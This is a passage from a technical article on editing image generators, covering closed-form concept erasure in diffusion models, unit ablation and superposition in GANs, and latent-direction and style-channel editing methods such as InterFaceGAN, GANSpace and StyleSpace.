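Researchers have also used model editing to change individual facts in language models. Yang and colleagues note that these researchers choose which layer to edit by tracing the effects of particular words.

### Editing text-to-image models

In text-to-image diffusion models, the most convenient weights to rewrite are in the cross-attention layers, which combine the prompt with the forming picture. A text encoder first turns the prompt into lists of numbers, called embeddings. The cross-attention layers then multiply each embedding c by weight matrices, much as a GAN layer multiplies a key by W. If an editor changes these matrices so that the embedding for "Van Gogh" produces the same output as the one for "painting", prompts that mention Van Gogh should give ordinary paintings.

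*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced a widely used method of this kind, known as UCE. It chooses the W that minimises

Σ ‖Wcᵢ − W₀cᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖².

As *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains, the first term replaces each unwanted concept cᵢ with a substitute cᵢ*, and the second preserves a list of other concepts cⱼ. The third limits the overall change and ensures that the solution exists. The editing is called "closed-form" because the expression has an exact solution that the program can compute directly, without searching for it.

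For one unwanted concept c, the solution is

W = W₀ + W₀(c* − c)(A⁻¹c)ᵀ, with A = ccᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ + λI,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the rank-one update from 2020 with A in place of C. One difference is that A contains the concepts the user has listed, while C summarises everything the generator draws. Another is that the new pair is now a goal and not a strict condition. The output for c moves only a fraction cᵀA⁻¹c of the way to the substitute, and this fraction is always below 1. It is smaller when the unwanted concept has more in common with the preserved ones.

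An edit's unintended changes depend heavily on which concepts it is set to preserve. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, erasing ten artists' styles also changed pictures in other styles, but preserving 500 or more other artists nearly eliminated this interference. Among later methods, MACE can remove up to 100 concepts and EMCID can make more than 1,000 changes at once, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). Both combine closed-form updates with some training.

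Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) tested UCE on newer models in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*. After UCE was used to remove an object from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 84.45% of the pictures from prompts naming that object no longer showed it. A classifier recognised other objects in 82.23% of the pictures that should have contained them, down from 94.3% before any edit. Results were similar for Flux, a diffusion model with 12 billion parameters, at 87.45% and 82.34%.

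Artistic styles were harder to remove. After the edit, 67.43% of Flux's pictures from prompts naming an erased style didn't show it. The figure was about 68% before the edit, so by this measure the edit had no effect. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share rose from about 38% to 61.78%, so the edit partly worked.

Repeated edits caused more serious problems. When Kumar and colleagues removed ten styles one after another, the performance of UCE and another closed-form method, LocoEdit, fell sharply because errors accumulated with each edit. Removing all the concepts together worked better, but that doesn't help an operator who discovers unwanted concepts over several months. Prompts designed to bring back an erased concept succeeded in 43.44% of attempts on the edited Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 58.08% on the original.

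Kumar and colleagues have a stake in these comparisons because they propose a rival method. It replaces the layer between the text encoder and the rest of the model with one that has learned separate features, then redirects the features for the unwanted concept. Their method did better in most of their tests, though UCE removed more objects from Stable Diffusion 3.5. UCE is also much quicker to set up. It needs about five seconds of preparation for that model and half a second for each concept, while their method takes about 100 minutes to train before its first edit.

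Other recent work tries to make closed-form edits narrower. *Empty SPACE* repeats the update so that many weights in the new matrix are zero. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman and colleagues (2026) compute a direction that gives less weight to whatever the retained concepts depend on, which is close to the original purpose of C⁻¹k*. They apply this direction to the cross-attention values while the model runs, without changing the weights.

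## Why editing single units is unreliable and spills over

An edit to a few units can do too little or too much. The conference tables only shrank, and later layers suppressed most of the inserted doors, while zeroing 60 watermark units distorted the rest of the picture. There are four likely causes: one concept may depend on many units, one unit may serve several concepts, later layers may undo the change, and training may never have aligned concepts with individual units. Much of the evidence comes from classifiers, so it is often unclear how far it applies to generators.

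### Checking an edit

A few well-chosen pictures can make a bad edit look good, so the most basic check is to switch off an equal number of random units and compare the results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) did this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, using AlexNet classifiers trained to recognise scenes. Switching off the ten units that mattered most for a type of scene lowered accuracy on that type by more than 40% on average, while switching off ten random units made almost no difference.

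Random units can be a weak control because many of them may be nearly inactive. Suppose 20 tree units each have an activation of 5 and 20 random units each have 0.5. Zeroing the tree units removes ten times as much signal, so it would probably change the picture more even if those units had nothing to do with trees. A fairer control uses random units with similar activations.

Plotting the effect against the number of units edited shows whether a fixed number, such as 20, is too small to remove the object or so large that some units add only side effects.

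LPIPS outside the target region measures those side effects, but its average over thousands of pictures can hide severe damage to a few, so it makes sense to look at the pictures that changed most.

The network that measures the result should differ from the one that helped choose the units, because the edit may otherwise exploit a weakness in that network. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made AlexNet label a variety of pictures "ostrich" by changing pixel values by less than 1% of their range on average. In tests on handwritten digits, changes designed for one network also fooled others in 2% to 87% of cases. The highest rates were between simple networks of the same type, so the measuring network should have a different design if possible.

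Units chosen on one set of pictures also need testing on another set. A harder test is to retrain the model from different random starting weights. Unit 43 in the new model will usually have nothing to do with unit 43 in the old one, so the editor has to repeat the search and see whether it finds units that work equally well.

Zhou and colleagues used three of five AlexNets to learn how a unit's match with visual concepts relates to the scene whose recognition worsens most when the unit is off. In the other two networks, this relationship predicted the right scene, out of 365, for 38.67% of units, so it partly carries over to a retrained classifier. In 2018, Bau and colleagues compared the removal of windows from generated images across five kinds of scene, but they used only one generator for each kind, so the differences may partly reflect chance in training.

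### Choosing the value for a unit that is off

An editor can ablate a unit by setting its activations to zero or to their average, or by replacing them with the unit's activations from another picture.

Setting a unit to zero is risky if it never takes that value in ordinary pictures. If a unit always stays between 8 and 12, the later layers have never received a zero from it, so their response is unpredictable, and the average of 10 would be safer. But the average can be worse than zero for a unit that is usually off. If a tree unit is 0 at 90% of positions and 10 at the rest, its average is 1, a value it never takes. Setting it to 1 everywhere could put a faint trace of a tree across the sky and walls.

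In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) switched off units in classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, by setting each unit's activation either to zero or to its average. As they switched off more units, using zero did significantly less damage than using the average. This may be because their networks replace negative activations with zero, so zero was probably a common value for many units.

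This doesn't settle the question for generators. Progressive GANs weaken negative activations but don't remove them, so a unit's value can fall below zero. The dissection studies used zero throughout and didn't compare it with other values. The distortion after zeroing the 60 watermark units might equally have come from the choice of zero or from losing whatever else those units contributed.

Copying activations from a picture without trees sets each unit to a value it normally takes, but the combination may still be new. For example, if two units always have equal activations, copying only one can leave one at 0 and the other at 10. The editor can try all three values on the same pictures. If the trees disappear each time but the walls change only when the units are set to zero, then the zero value caused the side effect, not the choice of units.

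### One concept in many units

A concept in a generator can depend on many units. One layer of the dining-room generator had 31 units for tables and their parts, and the kitchen generator often drew windows while unit 314 was inactive. The church generator still drew nearly half of its tree pixels with 20 tree units turned off.

The units may duplicate one another or each contribute a share of the signal, and the two cases call for different edits. Suppose a later layer produces a tree if it receives a signal of at least 1. If four units each supply a signal of 1, the tree stays until the editor has switched off all four. If each supplies 0.25, switching off any one of them removes the tree. If the tree's size is instead proportional to the total signal, switching off each unit shrinks it by a quarter of its original size.

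The tree area in the church generator's images kept falling as Bau and colleagues switched off larger sets of units. This looks like the third case, but an average over many pictures can be misleading here too. If one tree vanishes after 5 units are switched off, another after 12 and another after 30, the average falls gradually even though each tree disappears suddenly. Plotting the effect separately for each picture would distinguish gradual from sudden loss.

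If a network has several copies of a unit, switching them off one at a time can also wrongly suggest that none of them matters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites this redundancy as a reason to distrust tests of single units in classifiers.

How widely a concept spreads across units depends partly on training. Dropout, a common technique, switches off random units during training, which encourages the network to work without any one of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can do this by storing the same information in several units. Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half of the units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. Removing a single unit then did much less damage to the network's recognition of any type of scene, and far fewer units matched a recognisable concept. A generator trained in a similar way might therefore be hard to edit through single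 units, even if its pictures were just as good.

### Several concepts in one unit

A unit can also respond to unrelated things. Yosinski's "dog" unit conv5_2 responded to flowers, and one unit in the living-room generator was active on both sofas and ceilings. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the input, such as a tree or a curve) than it has dimensions.

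Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small network to study this. It compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h, then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and b is a list of constants. You can picture each feature's column in W as an arrow in the space of h. The network recovers a feature by computing how far h extends along that feature's arrow.

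In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were nearly always present, it stored the two most important ones as directions at right angles and did not store the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

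The pentagon works because rare features seldom occur together. Suppose each arrow has length 1 and only one feature is present, at strength 1. The reading for that feature is 1. The two neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees away, so their readings are cos 72° = 0.31, and the other two are 144 degrees away, with readings of −0.81. Adding a constant of −0.31 to every reading brings the neighbours to 0, and ReLU then sets the negative readings to 0. Only the correct feature remains, with a reading of 0.69. The trained network uses slightly longer arrows to make up for the loss. Without ReLU, the unwanted readings would always add more error than storing the extra features removed, so a purely linear network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

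The same geometry can explain how an edit spills over. Let the two numbers in h be two units, and name the five features tree, door, grass, window and car:

- tree: (1, 0)
- door: (0.31, 0.95)
- grass: (−0.81, 0.59)
- window: (−0.81, −0.59)
- car: (0.31, −0.95)

Unit 1 points exactly at the tree. With a threshold of 0.5, it would be active only for trees, so dissection would label it as a perfect tree unit. Setting it to zero gives these readings:

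| Feature present | Before the edit | With unit 1 at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | tree 0.69 | nothing |
| Door | door 0.69 | door 0.59, grass 0.25 |
| Grass | grass 0.69 | grass 0.04, door 0.25 |

The edit removes the tree, but nearly erases the grass and puts a faint door in its place. Choosing a better unit wouldn't help, because five arrows can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions. Unlike many real units, though, the two in this example can take negative values, which the threshold hides.

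Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the feature's arrow, Ŵᵢ is the same arrow scaled to a length of 1, and the sum runs over all the features, including the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1. In the pentagon, D = 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4, so five features share two dimensions. In larger experiments with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at certain fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/3 for triangles.

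In the toy networks, features that occur together tended to lie at right angles to each other, while features that rarely occur together tended to share dimensions. If generators do the same, switching off a tree unit would mostly damage things that seldom appear with trees, so someone who checked only pictures with trees would miss most of the damage. The GoogLeNet unit that responds to both cats and car bodies fits this pattern, though a single example is weak support.

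Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) takes their results as proof that superposition occurs in at least some situations, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. There is evidence that some units in image generators respond to several things, but the dissection studies don't test whether a shortage of dimensions causes this.

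A layer can have mixed units even when it has enough units to represent each concept separately, because the concepts may not line up with individual units. Suppose two units represent a tree as (0.7, 0.7) and a door as (0.7, −0.7). Each unit responds to both concepts, but the two directions are at right angles, so an editor could remove the tree without affecting the door by changing both units together.

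### Corrections by later layers

The clearest evidence that later layers can defeat an edit comes from the doors they suppressed. In one version of Progressive GAN, some later layers could also weaken an ablation, because they rescale the activations at each position to a standard size. Suppose a position in the next layer has a tree signal of 3 and a wall signal of 4. Rescaling this pair to a vector of length 1 gives 0.6 and 0.8. If an edit halves the tree signal to 1.5, the rescaled values are 0.35 and 0.94. The tree signal has fallen by about 41% instead of 50%, and the wall signal has risen by 17% although nobody edited it.

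This arithmetic shows how an edit could both do too little and spill over, but a real layer has hundreds of signals, so removing a few may have a much smaller effect. The network could also compensate in other ways. For example, a later unit might respond to the strongest of several tree signals, so if the editor removed that signal, the next strongest would take its place.

Recording the later layers with and without the ablation could test for compensation. If some tree units there become more active when the earlier ones are off, they may be compensating. Holding them at their original values would then show whether the tree disappears. Bau and colleagues traced inserted doors in this way but not removed trees, so compensation after an ablation in a generator remains an inference.

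Training can also move information between layers. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout in the fifth convolutional layer, removing units from the fourth layer did more damage than it did without that dropout. The network adapted over many rounds of training, so this process is separate from what happens in an edited generator, whose weights stay the same.

### Whether concepts need to line up with units

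A generator's training depends only on the finished pictures, so it doesn't require a separate unit for trees. Szegedy and colleagues doubted that single units had any special status in classifiers. They looked for the pictures

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩,

where φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for picture x, v is a list of weights, and the angle brackets mean the sum of the products. If v is 1 for one unit and 0 for the rest, the search finds the pictures that activate this unit most. Szegedy and colleagues also tried random weights.

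Szegedy and colleagues found that, for both handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the pictures that most strongly activated a random direction had as much in common as those that most strongly activated a single unit. For example, the top digits for one random direction had either a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. They concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole and not in the individual units.

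But they judged the pictures by eye and published only a few sets. Similar pictures tend to have similar activations, so the ten most extreme pictures in almost any direction are likely to resemble each other, even if the direction doesn't match a particular object.

A mathematical argument is due to Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled, in the usual informal sense, if changing one underlying factor, such as an object's size, changes only one of its variables. They proved that no method can guarantee this under the following assumptions:

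- There are at least two factors, and they are statistically independent, so p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_d).
- The method sees only the pictures, never the factors or any labels.
- Nothing about the method or the data favours one explanation of the pictures over another.

There are then infinitely many ways to mix every factor with every other while keeping their overall distribution the same. For example, let size s and colour c be independent numbers from the same bell curve with an average of 0. Define

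u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (s − c)/√2.

u and v are also independent and come from the same bell curve. A generator that starts from u and v can produce exactly the same pictures with the same probabilities as one that starts from s and c, so someone who sees only the pictures can't tell which pair it uses. But raising u by 1 while keeping v fixed changes both size and colour by 0.71.

The proof doesn't rule out disentangled representations in practice. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that suitable methods can exploit, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats this caveat. The theorem is also about underlying factors, not the units of a middle layer. A convolutional generator has built-in biases, such as applying the same filter at every position, so it doesn't meet the third assumption.

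In the accompanying experiments, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which learn to compress pictures into a few numbers and reconstruct them. They tried six methods for separating factors on seven sets of simple pictures, with six strengths per method and 50 random starts per strength. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers couldn't reliably identify the good models without labels. These networks had only ten latent numbers, and the pictures were much simpler than pictures of churches or kitchens, so the results are at most a warning for generators of real scenes.

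Classifiers can also do without selective units, which respond mainly to one class. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised such units during training. The networks didn't need to learn them, and sometimes learning them made performance worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters early in training. A network may therefore develop selective units because they help it learn, even if it could later do without them.

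### What happens when the units are mixed

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested whether randomly mixing the units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes changes how many concepts they match. If units had no special status, mixing them should make no difference.

They applied a random rotation Q to its 256 units. With two units, a rotation by 45 degrees turns (10, 0) into about (7.1, 7.1), so a signal that was in one unit is now in both. With 256 units, each new channel is a weighted sum of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information. If g is the rest of the network and r′ = Qr is the rotated layer, then g(Qᵀr′) produces the same output as before, because Qᵀ reverses the rotation.

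For each channel, Bau and colleagues marked the positions with the highest 0.5% of activations and compared them with human labels for nearly 1,200 concepts. A match required an overlap (IoU) above 0.04. After the rotation, the layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, and the number of matches fell as they increased the rotation. Concepts in this layer therefore match individual units far more often than they match random directions.

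This result limits the claim by Szegedy and colleagues but doesn't contradict everything they observed. One fifth of the matches remained, so a random direction can still correspond to a concept. A rotated channel might also correspond to something without a label. The longer study *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) likewise concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than expected for a basis (a set of axes) of the space.

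A match with a concept doesn't show that a unit has any effect, so Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when units are removed. They rotated layers of AlexNet and ResNet18, another classifier, and removed one rotated direction at a time. This damaged the most affected class less than removing ordinary units did. Units therefore contribute to particular classes more than random directions do.

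Elhage and colleagues argue that steps such as ReLU make features more likely to line up with units. ReLU treats each unit separately, so the layer's axes are not interchangeable with other directions. For example, ReLU changes (5, −5) to (5, 0), but if the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees to (7.1, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged. Superposition can work against this alignment.

Both rotation tests used classifiers, but one could run the same test on the church generator by rotating the layer that contains the tree units, choosing the 20 rotated directions that best match trees, and switching them off. If that removed as many trees with as little damage elsewhere, the original units would have no advantage for editing.

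### Ski resorts and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues seemed to have strong evidence against paying attention to selective units. They measured selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for ski resorts and 1 elsewhere scores 0.8. They then removed units and measured the effect on the whole test.

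Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were not especially important. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In a network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. The researchers warned that methods based on single units, including activation maximisation, might be misleading.

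The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues appears to show the opposite. They used the training photographs to rank the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much each one mattered for recognising ski resorts. They then removed the top 20 and tested the network on separate photographs. Its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy at choosing the right label from all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

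When only those 20 units were kept and the other 492 were removed, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, but accuracy across all scenes fell to 2.1%. The pattern held for other scenes. Removing each scene's 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that scene.

Removing a single unit can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy on a few classes while barely changing its overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues removed a unit in AlexNet that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes and equal numbers of test photographs in each, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365 = 0.06 points. Removing a unit can also improve accuracy on some classes, which offsets some of the losses in the average. More generally, removing more selective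 units did more damage to the most affected class, even though selectivity was a poor guide to the effect on overall accuracy.

The two studies also chose units differently. Morcos and colleagues asked whether a unit's selectivity predicts its importance, while Bau and colleagues picked units because removing them damaged recognition of one particular class. A unit for snow can be very important for recognizing ski resorts without being selective for them, since it also responds to glaciers and snowy fields.

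Removing the 20 units affected more than ski resorts, even though overall accuracy changed little. A drop of 0.7 points averaged across 365 classes adds up to about 256 points. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of them, so the other classes must have lost more than 150 points in total, though some of those losses may be small and spread over many scenes. An average over thousands of generated pictures could hide similar damage from someone editing an image generator.

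### Single activations in diffusion models

The 2026 repair method for diffusion models by Lim and colleagues avoids one source of spillover by selecting which activations to edit separately for each picture. An activation that causes a flaw in one picture can therefore stay unchanged in another.

The method reduced bodily defects much more in the convolutional Stable Diffusion XL than in the two transformer-based models. The analysis by Elhage and colleagues suggests a possible reason. In a transformer, the main stream of activations passed between layers has no step that makes its individual axes special, so features are less likely to line up with them. The inner layers that process this stream do have such a step. But the three models also differ in other ways, and Lim and colleagues didn't run a rotation test, so this explanation is a guess.

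## Directions, style channels and learned features as alternatives to single units

If no single unit matches a concept, an editor can change a weighted combination of variables instead, or look for variables that match it better. Researchers have tried both, first in GANs and later in diffusion models. The methods differ in how much labelling they need, how small an area of the image they can edit, and how much else they change.

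### Latent directions from labelled attributes

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, edited the latent vector of a Progressive GAN that generates faces. Their method, InterFaceGAN, starts with a classifier that scores faces for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. They generated 500,000 faces, scored them, and kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring for each attribute. They trained a linear support vector machine on most of these to find the flat boundary that best separates the latent vectors of the two groups.

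To edit a face, the program moves its latent vector straight towards or across the boundary:

z_edit = z + αn,

where n is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary and α is the size of the move. For age, a positive α makes the face older and a negative one makes it younger.

Each of the five boundaries put at least 95.6% of the held-out extreme faces on the correct side. On the 480,000 less extreme faces, the pose boundary matched the classifier's label 90.3% of the time, but the age boundary matched it only 75.3% of the time. Ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces probably explain part of the drop, since the classifier is less reliable on them too.

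Shen and colleagues measured entanglement by calculating the cosine n₁ᵀn₂ between two attributes' directions, which is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. They also measured how strongly the classifier's scores for the two attributes correlate across the generated faces.

| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
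| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Pose and glasses | −0.04 | 0.00 |

Here the positive directions are older, male and wearing glasses, so making a face older also pushes it towards looking male and wearing glasses. The generator probably learned this from its training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

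The program can remove a correlated attribute by subtracting its share of the direction:

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂.

For age and glasses, this means subtracting 0.38 times the glasses direction from the age direction. The result is at right angles to the glasses direction, so moving along it should not add or remove glasses. It keeps 1 − 0.38² = 0.86 of the original component along the age direction, so little of the intended effect is lost. Adding glasses while holding both age and gender fixed keeps less, about 0.71 of the component along the glasses direction. In the published examples, faces get glasses without getting older or changing gender, though in one of them the hair blends into the background.

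These edits can't be limited to a chosen part of the image, and large ones change the whole face. Once a latent vector is more than about 5 units from the boundary, the face no longer looks like the same person. A random latent vector has less than a one in a million chance of being that far away, so the generator has had almost no training on such inputs.

### When right angles are not enough

The calculation assumes that each attribute changes in proportion to the distance from its boundary. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested the side effects directly by editing 2,000 faces and running the classifier on the results. In the Progressive GAN, adding glasses raised the age score a lot, but making a face older hardly changed the glasses score.

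The cosine can't measure this difference because it is symmetric. One possible explanation is that few of the generated faces have glasses, so most are far from the glasses boundary and a small push towards it has no visible effect. The classifier may also exaggerate the effect of glasses on age. If older people wore glasses more often in the photographs it learned from, glasses alone could raise its age score.

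Such edits work better on StyleGAN's second latent vector, w, than on the random one, z. In w's space, called W, the attribute directions are almost at right angles to each other, and moving far along one changes fewer other attributes than in z's space, Z.

However, making a face older in W can still add glasses. Shen and colleagues suggest that the generator learned "older with glasses" as one style, in a direction at right angles to the direction for glasses alone. Projection then has almost nothing to subtract, so it can't remove the glasses. In Z, where the directions do overlap, projection removed them. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't prove that an edit changes only the intended attribute, and an editor also has to check the pictures.

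### Latent directions without labels

InterFaceGAN can find directions only for attributes that someone has chosen and can score. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) instead uses principal component analysis, which needs no labels. This analysis finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

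For StyleGAN, they generated a million vectors w and computed the components in about two minutes on a desktop computer. The edit is

w′ = w + Vx,

where the columns of V are the components and x is a list of slider settings, one for each component. BigGAN, another large GAN, has no W space, so they found the components in the activations of an early layer and then calculated which latent directions produce them. This took about an hour and a half.

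The components have no names, so a user labels each one by moving its slider and noting what seems to change in the pictures. The first 20 components contain the large changes in pose and viewpoint, and the first 100 account for 85% of the variation in w.

A component often changes several things at once. One of the strongest components for faces turns the head but also changes apparent gender. StyleGAN feeds w into every layer, so the user can apply a component to only some layers. Applying this one to only the first three layers turns the head with much less change to other attributes. Another component changes hair colour when the user applies it only to layers 7 and 8.

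Some edits still change more than one thing, even when they are restricted to certain layers. Making a car sportier also puts it on an open road, while making it more of a family car puts it in woods or city streets. Turning a dog's head often opens its mouth. Edits can also fail on certain pictures. The wrinkle control works on adults but not on children, and the make-up control does little or nothing to men's faces.

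These mixtures occur even though the components are nearly statistically independent. Knowing one component's value reduces the uncertainty about another by at most 0.3 bits, out of roughly 7 to 9. This fits the theorem by Locatello and colleagues, which shows that two independent variables can each control a mixture of size and colour. The components describe how w varies, and those variations needn't match the properties a person would name.

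Härkönen and colleagues compared their GANSpace edits by eye with edits from methods that use labels, and found their own slightly more entangled. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) found that GANSpace edits are varied and of high quality but "can be highly entangled". They got cleaner edits with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that are statistically independent rather than only uncorrelated.

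### Style channels in StyleGAN2

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, returned to single variables, this time using style values instead of units. In StyleGAN2, each convolutional layer converts w into a list of style values, one for each channel. Each value multiplies its channel's filter weights and so controls how strongly that channel varies. Wu and colleagues call these values style channels and the space they form StyleSpace, or S.

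A generator for 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images has 9,088 style channels, of which 6,048 control feature maps. The other 3,040 channels control the layers that turn feature maps into colours, and none of these channels had a local effect.

Ablating or inserting a unit overwrites its activations, possibly at only a few positions, while changing a style channel adjusts the channel's strength across the whole picture. The user can't choose where a style edit applies, but the feature map can still vary from place to place. If it is active only at the ears, the edit will mostly affect them. Adjusting a channel's strength may be gentler than forcing activations to a constant, though Wu and colleagues didn't compare the two.

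### Matching style channels to regions and attributes

To find channels that affect one region, Wu and colleagues calculated how much each part of the picture responds to a small change in each style value. They kept the most responsive positions on a 32 by 32 grid, as many as the region itself covers according to a segmentation network. The score is

overlap between the responsive positions and the region / (area of the region)².

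Dividing by the square of a region's area favours small regions. If a region covers 100 positions and 50 of them overlap, the score is 50/100² = 0.005. If it covers 10 positions and 5 overlap, the score is 5/10² = 0.05, ten times as high for the same proportion. For each channel, the researchers recorded the highest-scoring region in each of 1,000 pictures. They counted the channel as local if the same region scored highest in most pictures and at least twice as often as any other.

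In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels (30.9%) passed this test, compared with 15.3% for cars and 7.8% for bedrooms. The face photographs are aligned so that hair and mouths appear in nearly the same place, which may make it easier for a channel to specialise in them. The researchers also examined the ten most local channels for each of nine regions of the face and judged 62 of these 90 to have a meaningful effect. The ear channels included separate controls for the ear's visibility, its shape and an earring.

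A second search starts from pictures with a desired attribute, such as grey hair. The program expresses each style value as a number of standard deviations from the generator's average, then computes

θ = |average over the examples| / spread over the examples.

Suppose one channel averages 3 standard deviations above its overall mean in the grey-haired pictures, with a spread of 0.5. Its θ is 3/0.5 = 6. Another channel with the same average but a spread of 3 has a θ of only 1, because its value varies too much across the pictures to be a feature they share.

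Wu and colleagues tested this on 26 attributes, using 1,000 examples each, and checked the 30 highest-ranked channels by hand. They found at least one clean single-channel control for 16 attributes, including smiling, glasses and grey hair. For 14 of these, the top-ranked channel was correct. In a further test on smiles, sideburns and grey hair with 20 examples, a correct channel ranked in the top five more than 92% of the time when the search was limited to channels local to the right region. By comparison, InterFaceGAN uses about 20,000 labelled examples for each direction.

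The other ten attributes included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". How young a face looks depends on wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, which have separate channels, so an editor has to change several together. Some of the 16 successes were imperfect. For example, the earring channel was still entangled with gender. The researchers had already excluded another 14 attributes that were too rare in the pictures, were too subjective or had no clear extreme.

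### Scores for disentanglement and side effects

To compare the latent spaces, Wu and colleagues trained regression models to predict attributes from the numbers in each space. The disentanglement score is high if each number captures at most one attribute, and the completeness score is high if at most one number controls each attribute. Informativeness measures how accurately the models predict the attributes. All three scores have a maximum of 1.

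| Comparison | Space | Numbers in the space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| First | W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| First | S | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Second | W+ | 9,216 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Second | S | 9,088 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

W+ gives every layer its own copy of w, which the user can change separately. The two comparisons used different pictures, so scores from one can't be compared with scores from the other. S does best in both. W+ has slightly more numbers than S, so having more numbers doesn't explain the result. Wu and colleagues point out that each number in W+ affects all the channels in a layer, while each number in S affects only one channel.

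These scores describe the spaces, not particular edits. For edits, the researchers introduced a measure called attribute dependency. The program changes a picture until a classifier's score for the target attribute has moved by a fixed amount, then measures how far the scores for all the other attributes have moved:

mean dependency = E[(1/k) Σ Δlᵢ/σᵢ].

Δlᵢ is the change in the score for attribute i, σᵢ is the standard deviation of that score, k is the number of other attributes, and E averages over pictures. If there are only two other attributes, and adding grey hair moves the glasses score by 0.2 standard deviations and the age score by 0.6, the mean dependency is 0.4. Methods should be compared at the same change in the target attribute, because a method could otherwise appear to have few side effects by doing very little.

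Wu and colleagues measured gender, grey hair and lipstick edits on 3,000 images. Edits to single style channels had a lower mean dependency than InterFaceGAN or GANSpace edits for all three attributes at every edit strength. They also changed the person's identity less, according to a face-recognition network. In the published examples, the InterFaceGAN edit for grey hair adds wrinkles and the GANSpace edit for lipstick lightens the whole face.

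The comparison somewhat favours style channels, because all three attributes had a good single channel. The classifiers are also imperfect. For example, the lipstick classifier could miss strong lipstick on a man, so the researchers used changes in its score instead of its yes-or-no answer.

The style-channel result is still the strongest evidence against dismissing single variables. A style channel is one number, like a unit's setting, and for 16 attributes, changing a single channel gave precise control. The unreliability of unit edits therefore depends on which variables the architecture provides, and doesn't come simply from editing one variable at a time.

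It is also surprising that these edits work so well, because changing one style value by itself usually gives a combination that no w could produce. The generator normally computes all 9,088 style values from the 512 numbers in w, so it can produce only a small part of the possible combinations. Using combinations outside that range can cause trouble when editing photographs. Wu and colleagues got the closest reconstructions by adjusting style values directly, but edits to those reconstructions looked the least natural.

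### Complications in diffusion models

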